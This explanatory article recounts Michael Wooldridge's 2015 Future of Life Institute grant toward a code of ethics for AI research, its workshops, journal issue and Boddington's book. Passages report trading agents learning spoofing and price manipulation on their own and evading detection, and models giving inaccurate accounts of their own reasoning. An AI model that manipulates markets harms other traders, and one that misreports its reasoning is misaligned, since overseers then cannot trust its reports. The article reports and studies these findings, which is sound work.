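# Michael Wooldridge's 2015 Future of Life Institute grant for a code of ethics for AI research

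## The 2015 award and what the Oxford team proposed

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, recommended a grant of $125,000 for a University of Oxford project called "Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research". The computer scientist Michael Wooldridge led the project with the philosophers Peter Millican and Paula Boddington. The team held workshops and edited a journal issue, and Boddington wrote a book on how to draw up such codes, though it does not contain one.

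A code of ethics is a written set of duties for the members of a profession or organisation, usually with a body that upholds it. A statement of principles is weaker, because it lists shared aims but binds nobody in particular and has no means of enforcement. *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (Boddington, 2017) lists the conduct codes of professional bodies separately from statements by prominent members of a profession, such as the principles for recombinant DNA research that biologists agreed at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The Asilomar AI Principles, which an FLI conference adopted in 2017, are also a statement in this sense.

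### The FLI grant round

The grant money came out of a three-day conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where the Future of Life Institute (FLI) brought together 79 people to discuss the future of AI. According to FLI's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), the meeting drew worldwide attention to an open letter on beneficial AI, which over 8,600 people signed, and produced a document of research priorities. It also led to a $10 million donation from the entrepreneur Elon Musk. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, quotes Musk as saying that he agreed with the leading AI researchers who thought safety important.

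FLI opened a competition for about $6 million of this on 22 January and closed the first stage on 1 March. Despite the short window, about 300 applicants requested a total of some $100 million, FLI's president Max Tegmark reported that month. He called the response overwhelming (Tegmark 2015, *AI grant results*).

The Future of Life Institute's call for proposals, *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), required projects to be topical and impactful. A topical project aimed to make AI more robust or more beneficial, rather than just more capable. Priority went to work that would still matter if AI came to "greatly supersede current capabilities", though near-term work could qualify if it looked like a first step toward long-term solutions. Reviewers were to judge impact by expected benefit per dollar, considering factors such as scientific rigour, the odds of success, the team's qualifications and the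 reach of the results beyond academia. FLI expected, very roughly, half the money to go to computer science, 20% to policy, 15% to law, ethics and economics together, and 15% to education.

The sample questions under law and ethics were about liability, autonomous weapons, privacy, and how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain material damage. None concerned a code for researchers. The list was explicitly incomplete, so this omission didn't rule out the Oxford project, but it suggests that the idea came from the applicants rather than the funder.

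Selection had two stages. A panel first screened summaries of 300 to 500 words, each with a rough budget and a CV, and advanced about a quarter of the applicants. Those teams had until 17 May to send full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed the proposals confidentially, and a panel met in late June to rank them and adjust budgets. On 1 July FLI announced 37 winning teams, or about one applicant in eight.

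By then there was a second funder, the US grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. It had read the first-round applications and concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded. It told FLI in about May that it planned to add at least $1 million, and it settled on $1,186,000 at the June panel meeting. In a review a year and a half later, Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 projects were below the funding line when it decided to contribute. It mostly avoided naming projects, so an outsider can't tell whether Oxford's was one of the eight.

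FLI has given the size of the round as $6.5 million, about $7 million and $7.1 million. Most of the variation seems to depend on what is counted. Musk's $6 million and Open Philanthropy's contribution made $7.186 million available, which is close to the two higher figures. The 37 recommended amounts in the annual report total $6,704,830. The terms of Musk's gift may explain part of the gap. The gift had to be paid out evenly at $2 million a year, which Open Philanthropy said made it nearly impossible to allocate in full if any of the projects ran for only one or two years.

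A later Future of Life Institute page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives the $6.5 million figure without a breakdown. The figure could mean that some teams drew less than the panel recommended, but that is a guess. The title of the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives a larger total, which appears to combine Musk's full $10 million, including the $4 million FLI held back for later, with Open Philanthropy's share.

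### How large the grant was

Oxford's $125,000 was a little under 2% of the recommended total. It was an ordinary sum for the round: of the 32 project grants, 15 were smaller and 16 were larger. (The other five awards were a research centre and four conference or education grants.)

The closest comparisons are two other projects on how people should govern AI. Peter Asaro of The New School was to receive $116,974, according to Future of Life Institute's *Regulating Autonomous Artificial Agents*, to study who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm that its makers could not predict. Heather Roff of the University of Denver was to receive $136,918, according to Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, to work out what human control over weapons should consist of. In their public abstracts, Asaro promised a book with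 recommendations for policymakers, and Roff promised a set of policy briefs and an open database of semi-autonomous weapons. The Oxford abstract named no particular product. The full proposal may well have named some, since FLI had asked applicants to say what they would deliver and when, but FLI published only summaries and abstracts.

The largest recommended grant was $1.5 million for Nick Bostrom's joint Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy, twelve times the sum for the code of ethics.

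Wooldridge's project was about the conduct of the people who build AI systems. Several larger grants also had "ethics" or "ethical" in the title, but Vincent Conitzer at Duke ($200,000), Daniel Weld at Washington ($200,000) and Francesca Rossi at Padua ($275,000) all proposed to build moral constraints or moral judgement into machines.

Spread over three years, Oxford's grant would have come to about $42,000 a year. Open Philanthropy was surprised at how cheap many of the projects were, and noted that an average of around $60,000 a year was less than it would expect one graduate student to cost.

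All of this concerns the amount recommended, and the amount paid may have been different. The money came from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a charitable account whose host makes the grants. FLI advised the fund, which then dealt with the universities. Multi-year awards went out as a series of one-year grants, and FLI made the later instalments depend on the project's success. FLI's record of the award, *Towards a Code of Ethics for AI Research* (2023), still gives only the recommended figure, with no sum paid and no end date.

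*Grants Timeline* (Kumar, 2016) gives end dates of 31 August 2016 for the round's one-year grants and 31 August 2018 for the rest, without assigning individual projects to either date. In October 2016, *AI Researcher Michael Wooldridge* (Kumar, 2016) still listed the journal issue among the team's ongoing work, and the book came out in 2017. This suggests a multi-year grant but doesn't prove it, since academics often finish writing after their funding ends.

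### Why a code looked attractive

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) had codes of ethics long before 2015, but these covered computing and engineering in general, and AI researchers had no code of their own. *Towards a Code of Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Davey, 2017), a profile of Boddington's work for FLI, reported that there was still no concrete ethical framework to guide everyone involved in developing AI.

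FLI's call for proposals gives a clue to why the gap started to bother people when it did. It described AI research up to then as having concentrated on techniques "neutral with respect to purpose". Researchers who see their work that way have little use for a code, because responsibility seems to fall on whoever applies the technique. The open letter of January 2015 urged researchers to care about the purpose as well. Once they accept that, they will naturally ask what they owe to everyone else, and medicine had been answering a similar question for decades.

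Researchers can also adopt a code without legislation. When Open Philanthropy explained its grant, it worried that work on AI risk might attract counterproductive regulation, although it expected the grant to reduce that danger on balance. Writing their own rules is an obvious way for researchers to get ahead of clumsy laws, but neither FLI nor the Oxford team made this argument in the published proposal. The team based its case on the example of medicine.

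### The proposal

The public text consists of a short summary for lay readers and a somewhat longer technical abstract, and Kumar reproduces both. It begins with the purpose of codes of ethics, which help researchers understand and anticipate the ethical issues their work may raise and give guidance on what counts as ethical behaviour. According to the abstract, codes are part of the research culture in medicine, and people who plan a study expect to consider its ethics explicitly. That habit was as worth borrowing as the codes themselves. The first step was to learn from the experience of medicine and other sciences with their codes.

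The second step was to apply the lessons to three areas where AI already raised ethical problems: medicine and biomedical technology, autonomous vehicles, and automated trading agents. In computer science, an agent is a system that acts on its own, within limits, to meet goals someone has given it. An automated trading agent chooses and places trades in a financial market without a human approving each one.

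The abstract calls the three areas "important and representative" but doesn't explain the choice. Davey later gave a reason: in each of them machines can do serious harm and take over responsibilities that used to belong to people. A medical system may miss a tumour, and a car may hit a pedestrian. Trading is perhaps the clearest case. Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan, who had a $200,000 grant in the same round to study AI risks to the financial system, pointed out in his summary that algorithms dominate trading in large classes of assets, at speeds well beyond human reaction times. Nobody can step in to judge a single trade at that speed, so people have to make any ethical judgements earlier, when they design the agent and decide to deploy it. A code for researchers could have some effect at that stage.

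The title describes a code for AI *research*, but the three areas are all applications, and the abstract does not address this difficulty. Someone who proves theorems about learning algorithms may never work with a hospital or a stock exchange, yet both may end up using the results. A code could hold that person responsible for foreseeable uses, or it could assign that responsibility to the people who build the products. Medicine is of limited help here because a clinical trial has identifiable patients from the start and a new algorithm usually doesn't.

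In the third and most speculative step, the team would ask whether a well-designed code for researchers could help them foresee, and perhaps lessen, the dangers of later work on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in most fields). This fitted FLI's stated priority for work relevant to very advanced systems. The abstract covers this step in one sentence, in which the team undertook to examine the question without assuming that the answer was yes.

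A code of ethics might help with superintelligence because it can influence researchers before they have built anything, and some of FLI's other grantees thought early action was necessary. In his summary for the policy centre, which FLI published alongside Wooldridge's, Bostrom cited nuclear fission as a case where policy had followed implementation, and warned that safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place. But he also named "bad actors", including irresponsible governments, as one of the dangers, and a professional code would do little to restrain them. Such a code restrains people who accept it or who answer to a body that does, and the Oxford abstract did not identify a body that might adopt or enforce it.

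In the summary, the team proposed only to "start developing" a code, and in the abstract to develop "a solid basis" for one. It didn't promise a finished code, so it is unfair to fault the project for not delivering one.

### The three researchers

The abstract describes the team as three Oxford researchers with expertise in artificial intelligence, philosophy and applied ethics, which are their respective fields.

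Wooldridge, then head of Oxford's Department of Computer Science, provided the project's expertise in AI. His research was on multi-agent systems, in which several agents interact and each pursues its own goals. The University of Oxford's *Inspired Research* (2016), the department's newsletter, reported that the ACM had made him a Fellow for that work, the only new Fellow from the UK. Millican was the project's philosopher. The University of Oxford lists him on the project's website as Gilbert Ryle Fellow and Professor of Philosophy at Hertford College, where Wooldridge also held a fellowship. In the summer of 2015, both men wrote articles for the newsletter on whether artificial intelligence had become a threat, according to the University of Oxford's *Events and News* page.

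Boddington, the applied ethicist, was a philosopher working as a senior researcher in the computer science department. The University of Oxford (2017) states that she wrote her book while working on the project. She is the sole author of both publications that Kumar lists for the grant.

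## The workshops, the journal issue and Wooldridge's research on multi-agent systems

The Oxford team held workshops in Oxford on 8 June 2016 and in New York on 9 July. Three of the four papers in the team's journal issue began as talks at the New York workshop.

### The two workshops

The Oxford Martin School hosted "A day of ethical AI at Oxford". Kumar reports that the aim was discussion between people in AI and people in ethics, mostly from nearby research centres that already had links. The team invited Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and two Cambridge centres, one for existential risk and one for the future of intelligence. The University of Oxford also lists visitors from the computer science departments at Liverpool and Cambridge, and from Microsoft. Kumar names no publication that came out of the day.

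The New York workshop, "Ethics for Artificial Intelligence", ran just before IJCAI, one of the main AI research conferences. Christopher Megone of Leeds University organised it with the three Oxford researchers. In their announcement, the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, they complained that much of the debate about AI's dangers had gone on in "a scientific vacuum", without AI researchers. They partly fixed this at the workshop, where more than half of the eleven talks had an AI researcher among the authors. FLI gave extra money for the workshop, which the organisers spent on bursaries for people who couldn't otherwise have come.

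The morning covered fairly near-term problems. Robert Wortham, Andreas Theodorou and Joanna Bryson reported early findings that people understood a robot better when they could see how it chose its actions. Rossi asked whether the formal methods that AI researchers use for preferences could also represent ethical theories, since preferences and ethical theories both rank actions by priority. Boddington spoke on what is distinctive about AI ethics, and hers was the only abstract about codes for the profession.

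Judging by the University of Oxford's *Abstracts, Ethics for AI Workshop, IJCAI-16, New York*, superintelligence took up most of the afternoon, and the speakers disagreed widely. The computer scientist Toby Walsh called his talk "The Singularity May Never Be Near", referring to the supposed point at which machine intelligence begins to far outpace ours. He noted that optimists and pessimists both rely on the idea, and thought it worth asking whether either might be right. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, assumed that smarter-than-human systems are worth planning for. He worried that a machine could understand what its designers meant and still not do it, so he discussed how a system might learn what to value from labelled examples.

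Wolfhart Totschnig thought this whole approach was probably a mistake. In his view, a superintelligence would pose the political problem of living peacefully alongside other intelligent agents when each side can hurt the other. He thought attempts at control might cause the catastrophe they were meant to prevent. Federico Pistono and Roman Yampolskiy were concerned with people who build harmful AI on purpose.

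The disagreement between Soares and Totschnig matters for a code of ethics. If Soares is right, researchers have a duty to solve a technical problem before they build certain systems, but if Totschnig is right, that duty could be counterproductive. No code will do much about the malicious people Pistono and Yampolskiy describe.

### The special issue

*Minds and Machines* is a journal on the philosophy of mind and computing, and its editor-in-chief, Mariarosaria Taddeo, sat on the New York workshop's programme committee. The team planned a special issue of the journal for early 2017. It came out that November as volume 27, issue 4, with a six-page introduction, *Minds and machines special issue* (2017). In the accepted manuscript of that introduction, titled *Minds and Machines Special Edition*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge raise an objection or an open question about each of the four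 papers.

Mario Verdicchio and Deborah Johnson argued that people fear AI largely because the word "autonomy" misleads them into imagining something like human free choice. People also forget that humans design, deploy and maintain every AI system, an oversight Verdicchio and Johnson call sociotechnical blindness. In their view, stories of AI disaster tend to give a superintelligence almost magical powers to act without human help. The editors replied that some fears have nothing to do with this confusion. Many people worry that algorithms make unjust decisions about them, and that worry seems well founded however one understands autonomy. The editors wanted empirical research into what the public fears.

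Kyle Bogosian, the one author who had not spoken in New York, asked how to build a moral machine when people disagree about morality. He favoured a method from the philosopher William MacAskill that treats moral theories like voters and gives each a weight equal to the machine's confidence in it. In a simplified example, a machine has three options, and under each theory the best option gets two points, the next gets one and the worst gets none.

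| Theory | Confidence | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | A, B, C | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Second | 35% | C, B, A | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Third | 25% | B, C, A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Total | | | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.95 |

Only the least trusted theory puts option B first, but it wins because it is a tolerable second choice under all the others. This result appeals to people who see ethics as a search for compromise, and much less to those who think some acts are simply forbidden. Boddington and colleagues made roughly this complaint, suspecting that the method suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, better than people with absolute principles. They also doubted its assumption that one moral theory is correct and that each candidate has some probability of being the correct one. They added that Bogosian had passed over an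 alternative, keeping a human involved in the decision.

Ugo Pagallo's paper was about law. Courts can fairly easily extend strict liability, under which someone pays for damage without being at fault, to robots. Criminal law is harder to extend because it needs a guilty party and an explicit rule that the party broke. Pagallo proposed working first on the rules for making rules. He pointed to Japan, where the government had set up special zones for testing robots so legislators could see what went wrong before they wrote permanent laws. He thought virtue ethics, which focuses on character more than on rules or results, fitted this experimental approach. The editors were unsure, because Aristotle developed virtue ethics in a society without rapid technological change. They also thought it remained to be seen what law would come out of the zones.

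The fourth paper, by Wellman and Uday Rajan, was on trading agents.

In October 2016 Kumar listed the planned topics as the law and autonomous vehicles, the ethics of trading systems, and superintelligence. Only the trading topic appeared in the issue as planned. The legal paper covers robots in general, and superintelligence is discussed mainly by Verdicchio and Johnson, who are sceptical about it. None of the four superintelligence talks from New York became a paper in the issue, and there is no paper on medicine, the first of the proposal's application areas.

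### How a trading agent could learn to manipulate a market

Rajan is a finance professor and Wellman's colleague at Michigan. They chose trading because autonomous agents were already operating in it, and they hoped its lessons would apply to other kinds of AI.

Their main example is arbitrage, which means buying an asset in one market and selling it at a higher price in another. *AI Researcher Michael Wellman* (Kumar, 2016) describes a share that trades at $30 in one market and $32 in another. For example, an agent that buys 100 of these shares for $3,000 and immediately sells them for $3,200 makes $200, less fees. If the second price drops to $29 before the sale goes through, the agent loses $100.

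Another difficulty for an arbitrage agent is deciding what counts as the same asset, as Wellman (2016) notes in *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets*, a talk from the month before the New York workshop. For instance, a fund that tracks a share index is nearly the same as the shares in the index, but their prices can diverge. Wellman and Rajan discussed arbitrage on index securities in an interview for Philosophical Disquisitions' *Episode #22* (2017).

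So far this is harmless, and even useful, since arbitrage brings prices into line. But Wellman described four levels of behaviour. At the lowest, the agent only searches for price gaps. At the second, it widens them by moving the market, for example by spoofing (placing orders it plans to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand). At the third, it creates new gaps by inventing financial instruments or deliberately fragmenting a market. At the fourth, it maliciously subverts the market, and Kumar mentions that an advanced agent might hack accounts to report false events.

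An agent can move from the first level to the second without a programmer asking for it, because the instruction to make money doesn't distinguish between finding a price gap and creating one. In the illustration, the agent holds 100 shares that it bought at $30 each, and it happens to place some large buy orders in the $32 market. Other traders see what looks like strong demand and bid the price up to $32.50. The agent sells its shares for $3,250, cancels its buy orders and makes $250. If it learns from profit, it will now be more likely to do the same again.

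People do this too. Wellman's slides reproduce a record from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority of orders by the trader Michael Coscia. Coscia bid for 17 lots at 115.86 and then, within a quarter of a second, offered 261 lots for sale at slightly higher prices. The apparent rush of sellers helped him get his 17 lots, and he cancelled the 261. Then he did the reverse. He offered 17 lots at 115.88, placed buy orders for 309, sold his 17 and cancelled the buy orders. The cycle took 609 milliseconds. A US jury convicted him of spoofing in 2015.

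US law defines spoofing as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade happens. The definition requires intent because honest traders also cancel orders frequently as prices change. In Coscia's case, a jury could judge a man's purposes. But if an agent learned the same pattern from experience, its programmer might have asked for profit without ever having heard of the pattern. The agent would place and cancel orders because doing so had been profitable, and it is quite unclear whether that counts as intent. Orders that would be a crime if a person planned them could therefore be legal if an algorithm learned to place them, even though the victims are the same. Wellman (2023) called this an "AI loophole" in *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*.

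The loophole may be narrower than it looks, because a firm that notices what its agent is doing and leaves it running has made a decision that a court can examine. But somebody has to notice, and Wellman warned the senators that manipulators can train against every improvement in detection. His group found that evading detection made the manipulation weaker, but he couldn't promise that it always would. Legislators could define manipulation by its effects instead of by intent, but then they would need another way to protect honest traders whose cancelled orders happened to move a price.

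In 2016 Wellman still listed as an open question whether a machine could learn manipulation automatically, but experiments have since shown that it can, at least in simulation. He told the Senate that his group had shown an AI learning to manipulate a financial benchmark when its only objective was profit. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a trading agent with the same goal discovered spoofing on its own, provided it could place and cancel orders. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, reports that simulated traders found ways to collude and to manipulate prices.

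The most detailed result is from Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, who cite Wellman and Rajan. In their simulated market, an order of size *v* moves the price permanently by an amount proportional to *v* to the power 0.1, so ten orders of one unit move the price about eight times as far as a single order of ten units. A trader can therefore buy in many small steps, driving the price up, and then sell everything in a few large orders that push it down much less. The researchers required the agent to end with no holdings, so any expected profit had to come from moving the price.

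Although the agent wasn't given the formula, it found profitable schemes at moderate volatility and beat a conventional method that was given the form of the equation but had to estimate the numbers in it. At low volatility the conventional method did better, and at high volatility neither worked. The researchers had chosen a market with a weakness, so the experiment doesn't show how common such weaknesses are. But it supports Wellman and Rajan's central worry, that an agent will find a weakness if one exists and nobody has told it not to.

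Boddington and colleagues objected to the paper on different grounds. Wellman and Rajan take the existing financial system for granted and ask how agents should behave within it. The editors thought AI might strain that system enough to raise questions about the system itself, including how it calculates economic value, so they were cautious about using finance as a model for AI in general. Their caution is fair, but it doesn't weaken the argument about intent, which applies wherever the law assumes that a person made the decision.

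Of the four papers, this one did the most to further the Oxford proposal, which had named trading agents as one of its areas. Oxford supplied the workshop and the journal issue, but Kumar lists the workshop version among the publications of Wellman's own FLI grant.

### Wooldridge's research on multi-agent systems

A stock market full of trading programs is a multi-agent system, and its outcomes depend on how the programs respond to one another. When the ACM made Wooldridge a Fellow, it also cited his work on "the formalization of rational action" in such systems, according to Inspired Research's *The future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Acting rationally here means doing what best serves your goals given what the others are doing.

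During the grant years, Wooldridge and his Oxford colleagues were developing an approach they called rational verification. It builds on model checking, an older technique in which a computer tests whether a property holds in every possible run of a mathematical model of a system. This test is often too strict for systems of self-interested agents, because many of the possible runs would require an agent to act against its own goals, and there is little reason to expect those runs to happen.

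Rational verification covers only runs that can result from a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own strategy. One can then ask whether a given property holds in the run produced by at least one equilibrium, or in the runs produced by all of them.

For example, suppose two driverless cars are at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Each car's goal is to get across eventually, and crossing takes one unit of time. If both enter at once, they crash and neither gets across. Ordinary model checking shows only that a crash is possible. But a crash can't happen in any equilibrium, because either car would do better to let the other cross first and then cross itself.

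When the agents' goals are written in linear temporal logic, a standard language for describing what happens over time, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. The method is therefore far from being able to analyse a real stock exchange. The result also depends on the agents being rational and on the modeller knowing what they want. Kumar recounts how a faulty program at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of bad orders in 2012 and lost $440 million in 45 minutes. An analysis that assumes rational agents does not cover faults of this kind.

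This research might have contributed to a code of ethics. The code could, for example, require designers to show that manipulation isn't profitable in any equilibrium of a simplified market model, which would be much more exact than a duty to avoid harm.

But none of the project's outputs appears to use Wooldridge's technical results. Other people wrote the four journal papers. The editors' introduction mentions multi-agent systems once, in a remark about how fast computers are and how widely people can replicate them. Boddington's book is about moral philosophy and professional codes, and Wooldridge's foreword to it doesn't mention his research. The grant and the research are connected only in that both are about autonomous agents and include trading as an example.

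Wellman's research is closer to the journal issue. In *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, Wang and Wellman simulated a market in which some traders use the list of outstanding orders to predict prices and others ignore it. A spoofer can exploit the traders who use the list. Wellman's group then looked for combinations of strategies that would be stable with a spoofer in the market. Wooldridge asks this kind of question too, but he uses logic where the Michigan group runs large numbers of simulations.

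### Wooldridge on the risks of AI

Wooldridge was less worried about superintelligence than many of FLI's supporters. After the 2015 newsletter article on whether AI had become a threat, he returned to the subject in June 2017 in his foreword to Boddington's book, which appeared in a Springer series he co-edited. He wrote that AI was in one of its periodic booms, with real progress in machine learning and "massive media hype". He expected trouble over jobs, privacy, healthcare and autonomous weapons, whether or not intelligent machines were on the way. He believed people should think about ethics for AI. Ethical codes have a long history in science, he remarked, "but not an untroubled one", and he wanted anyone who wrote one for AI to learn from it.

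He was blunter in *Should we fear The Terminator?* (2020), an article for his college, Hertford. He wrote that the idea of waking up one morning to find superintelligent machines "isn't remotely plausible". Borrowing a comparison from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, he said that nobody built a Boeing 747 by accident in a garden shed, and that general AI would take even longer than the 747 did. He added that existing techniques were all aimed at narrow tasks, and researchers didn't know where to start on anything broader.

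Parts of this are now out of date. Wooldridge's examples of what a general AI would do included holding a conversation, inventing a joke and critiquing a film, all of which language models now do. He was right that such systems would take long and expensive engineering, but the engineers didn't foresee the results. Wellman told the Senate in 2023 that the quality of those results had surprised even experts in language models, and he advised the senators not to believe anyone who claimed to know where AI would be in a year.

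## The 2017 book on how to write a code for AI

The project's main output was Boddington's book *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*, which Springer published in November 2017. In 111 pages, Boddington examines how codes work in older professions, why AI fits that model badly, and how someone might write a code anyway, but she doesn't draft one.

She was open about this. In *Rage for and against the machine*, an interview for Oxford alumni, Lofthouse (2018) objected that nobody could settle in two pages whether moral progress exists, the question in one of her section titles. She replied that she wanted to help a conversation along, not provide answers. Davey reports that she hoped the discussion would eventually produce a code. The team listed more basic questions on the project's University of Oxford page: what codes are for, who should write and enforce them, and whether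 they have drawbacks.

Millican explained in his foreword why he thought a philosopher should do this groundwork. He considered much of what people had said about the ethics of AI "philosophically simplistic and crude". He saw no more reason to expect special moral insight from entrepreneurs or AI pioneers than to expect arms manufacturers to be authorities on the ethics of war. He called medical ethics probably the closest relative of AI ethics. Boddington had worked in medical ethics for years and relies on the comparison throughout the book, but her main conclusion is about where it fails.

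The book received at least two academic reviews, by Weber-Guskar (2018) in a German journal of moral philosophy and by Naudts (2019) in *Delphi*, a journal on emerging technologies.

### What a professional code depends on

Boddington had already discussed the subject in her New York workshop paper, "The Distinctiveness of AI Ethics, and Implications for Ethical Codes". In the book, she starts from the older professions.

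Every profession has an expertise gradient, meaning that its members have more knowledge and control than their clients and the public. A patient can't easily tell a good surgeon from a bad one, or check whether an operation was necessary. Most of the familiar duties in professional codes respond to the vulnerability this creates. They require members to keep their skills up to date, turn down work they aren't competent to do, be honest about the risks, and obey the law.

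Somebody also has to enforce those duties. This is feasible in medicine because everyone knows who is a doctor, and a doctor who loses registration can't practise. Softer pressures help too, since professionals have income and social standing to lose and usually respect the body that speaks for them.

Finally, professionals need reasonable control over what they produce. Boddington told Davey that an engineer can't get away with saying he didn't know a building would fall down, because he is supposed to have worked it out mathematically. Some uncertainty is tolerable, but it makes little sense to use a code to hold people responsible for results they could neither foresee nor prevent.

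AI fits this pattern badly because anyone can develop it without a licence. Boddington imagines a self-taught programmer building something powerful in their mother's basement. The IEEE had more than 400,000 members when she wrote, which gave its work on AI ethics some weight, but a developer who quits the IEEE can keep working. She calls the field a "Wild West" in which nobody is sure who should have authority.

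A few companies and individuals control much of the money, technical capacity and personal data. Their advantage over the public is growing, while they understand and control their own products less and less. Boddington notes that this is the reverse of what anyone would want.

Concentration has one advantage for a code that she doesn't discuss. If a handful of companies build the most capable systems, rules that bind those companies will cover much of the danger without anyone having to license individual programmers. Programmers working alone are a separate problem, which a professional code is probably not the right way to address.

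Ordinary codes cover how professionals behave and how their products or services affect people. Boddington concludes that a code for AI must also cover how machines behave, because an autonomous system can do things that its makers neither chose nor understand. She doubts that developers can solve this by building moral judgement into the machine and deferring to it. At the Nuremberg trials, the judges rejected Nazi defendants' plea that they had only followed orders. She draws the lesson that people can't hand over their moral responsibility, whether to a commanding officer or to a computer.

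She also expects that AI will need many codes. Doctors can agree that medicine is for health, even if they argue about what health is, but AI has no comparable purpose. A rule general enough to cover both a search engine and a surgical robot would give the engineers of either very little guidance.

### A diagnostic system and a drug

Much of Boddington's argument depends on the black box problem, the difficulty of knowing why a machine-learning system produced a given output. She compares it with medicine, where doctors often don't fully understand how a treatment works and can't predict all its side effects. Patients accept this because there are regulations, somebody is accountable, and medical knowledge steadily improves. She argues that AI needs similar safety checks, but that its makers may have to design them for decisions that nobody can explain "even in principle".

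Suppose a hospital uses a program to look for tumours on chest scans, and the program misses one. If a drug had harmed the patient, the doctor could at least say that she prescribed it because the patient had a certain condition and trials had shown certain benefits and risks. The program's developers can say what data they trained it on and how often it is wrong on average, but they may have no idea why it missed this tumour. Yet they may have been competent, honest about the error rate and within the law, and the radiologist may have used the program as instructed. Everyone would then have met the duties in an ordinary code, even though nobody could explain the program's decision.

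Rules about the machine's behaviour would help a little. A code could require the program to pass doubtful scans to a radiologist and to log every result so that others can investigate mistakes. Boddington doesn't draft rules like these, but she suggests borrowing from adaptive licensing, in which regulators release a drug earlier than usual and monitor its effects closely in real time. She told Davey that developers who can't guarantee control should say how much they know, how much they don't know and what the risks are.

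The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine is not so different. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and he thought proven accuracy should often count for more than an explanation. He has a point, because a trial can measure how often a program misses tumours without anyone examining how it works.

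But a program can be accurate for the wrong reasons. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, found that their networks often did worse on X-rays from hospitals they hadn't trained on. The networks could also identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common in one system than in another, so the networks could improve their predictions by identifying the system, without using any evidence from the patient's lungs. This is a good reason to want an explanation of how a program works as well as a trial.

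Researchers can now supply some explanations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced the internal computations of one of the company's models. In one test, they described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and abdominal pain and asked which other symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. They found internal activity representing pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt hadn't named. When they suppressed this activity, the model suggested a different symptom. A doctor would give a close to identical reason for checking for visual disturbances. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

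Asking the model is less reliable. In the same study, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer along one path and working out the last digit along another. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%.

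So "even in principle" now looks too pessimistic, and Boddington herself noted that experts disagreed about whether machines could be made to explain themselves. A code still faces a practical difficulty, because a developer can't promise that an explanation will be available for a particular scan that ends up in court.

### How codes fail and how they do harm

Boddington uses Germany's 1931 guidelines on new therapies and human experiments to show that a good code protects nobody when the institutions around it are corrupt. The guidelines, issued by the interior minister, were impressive for their time. They required doctors to obtain informed consent and record it in writing, set out who was responsible for what, and prohibited experiments on the dying. Within a few years, doctors who knew these rules were taking part in some of the worst medical atrocities in history.

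She also argues that codes can make matters worse. People may treat compliance as box-ticking. Hospital staff, for example, talk of "consenting the patient", as though consent were something they did to a patient. People may also obey the letter of a code but ignore its spirit, for example by seeking out a lenient ethics board or moving a study to a country with looser standards. Once an organisation has a code, or a chief values officer, people there may feel that ethics is no longer their job.

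A code can also calm the public without changing anything the public was worried about. AI companies have an obvious motive to offer this kind of reassurance, and they may fool themselves too. Boddington cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. By her account, Milgram found that volunteers who voiced moral doubts could still see themselves as good people, which made it easier to keep pressing the switch. Publishing a set of principles might reassure a company in the same way.

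Strict codes also have drawbacks. The Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines refuses military funding. It also won't work with a civilian institution if 15% or more of that institution's projects over the past five years had such funding. Boddington points out that this policy excludes researchers who can't find money elsewhere, though she doesn't say it is wrong. A professional body with members in poorer countries would probably not want that rule.

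Copying the rules of another field is also risky. In *Rocky ethical territory to traverse to reach AI code*, an article for her department, Boddington gives the example of social science, where regulators applied a model designed for medical research and, she believes, hampered a lot of valid work. This is a useful caution from someone with a background in medical ethics, and it applies to the Oxford proposal, which had taken medicine as its model.

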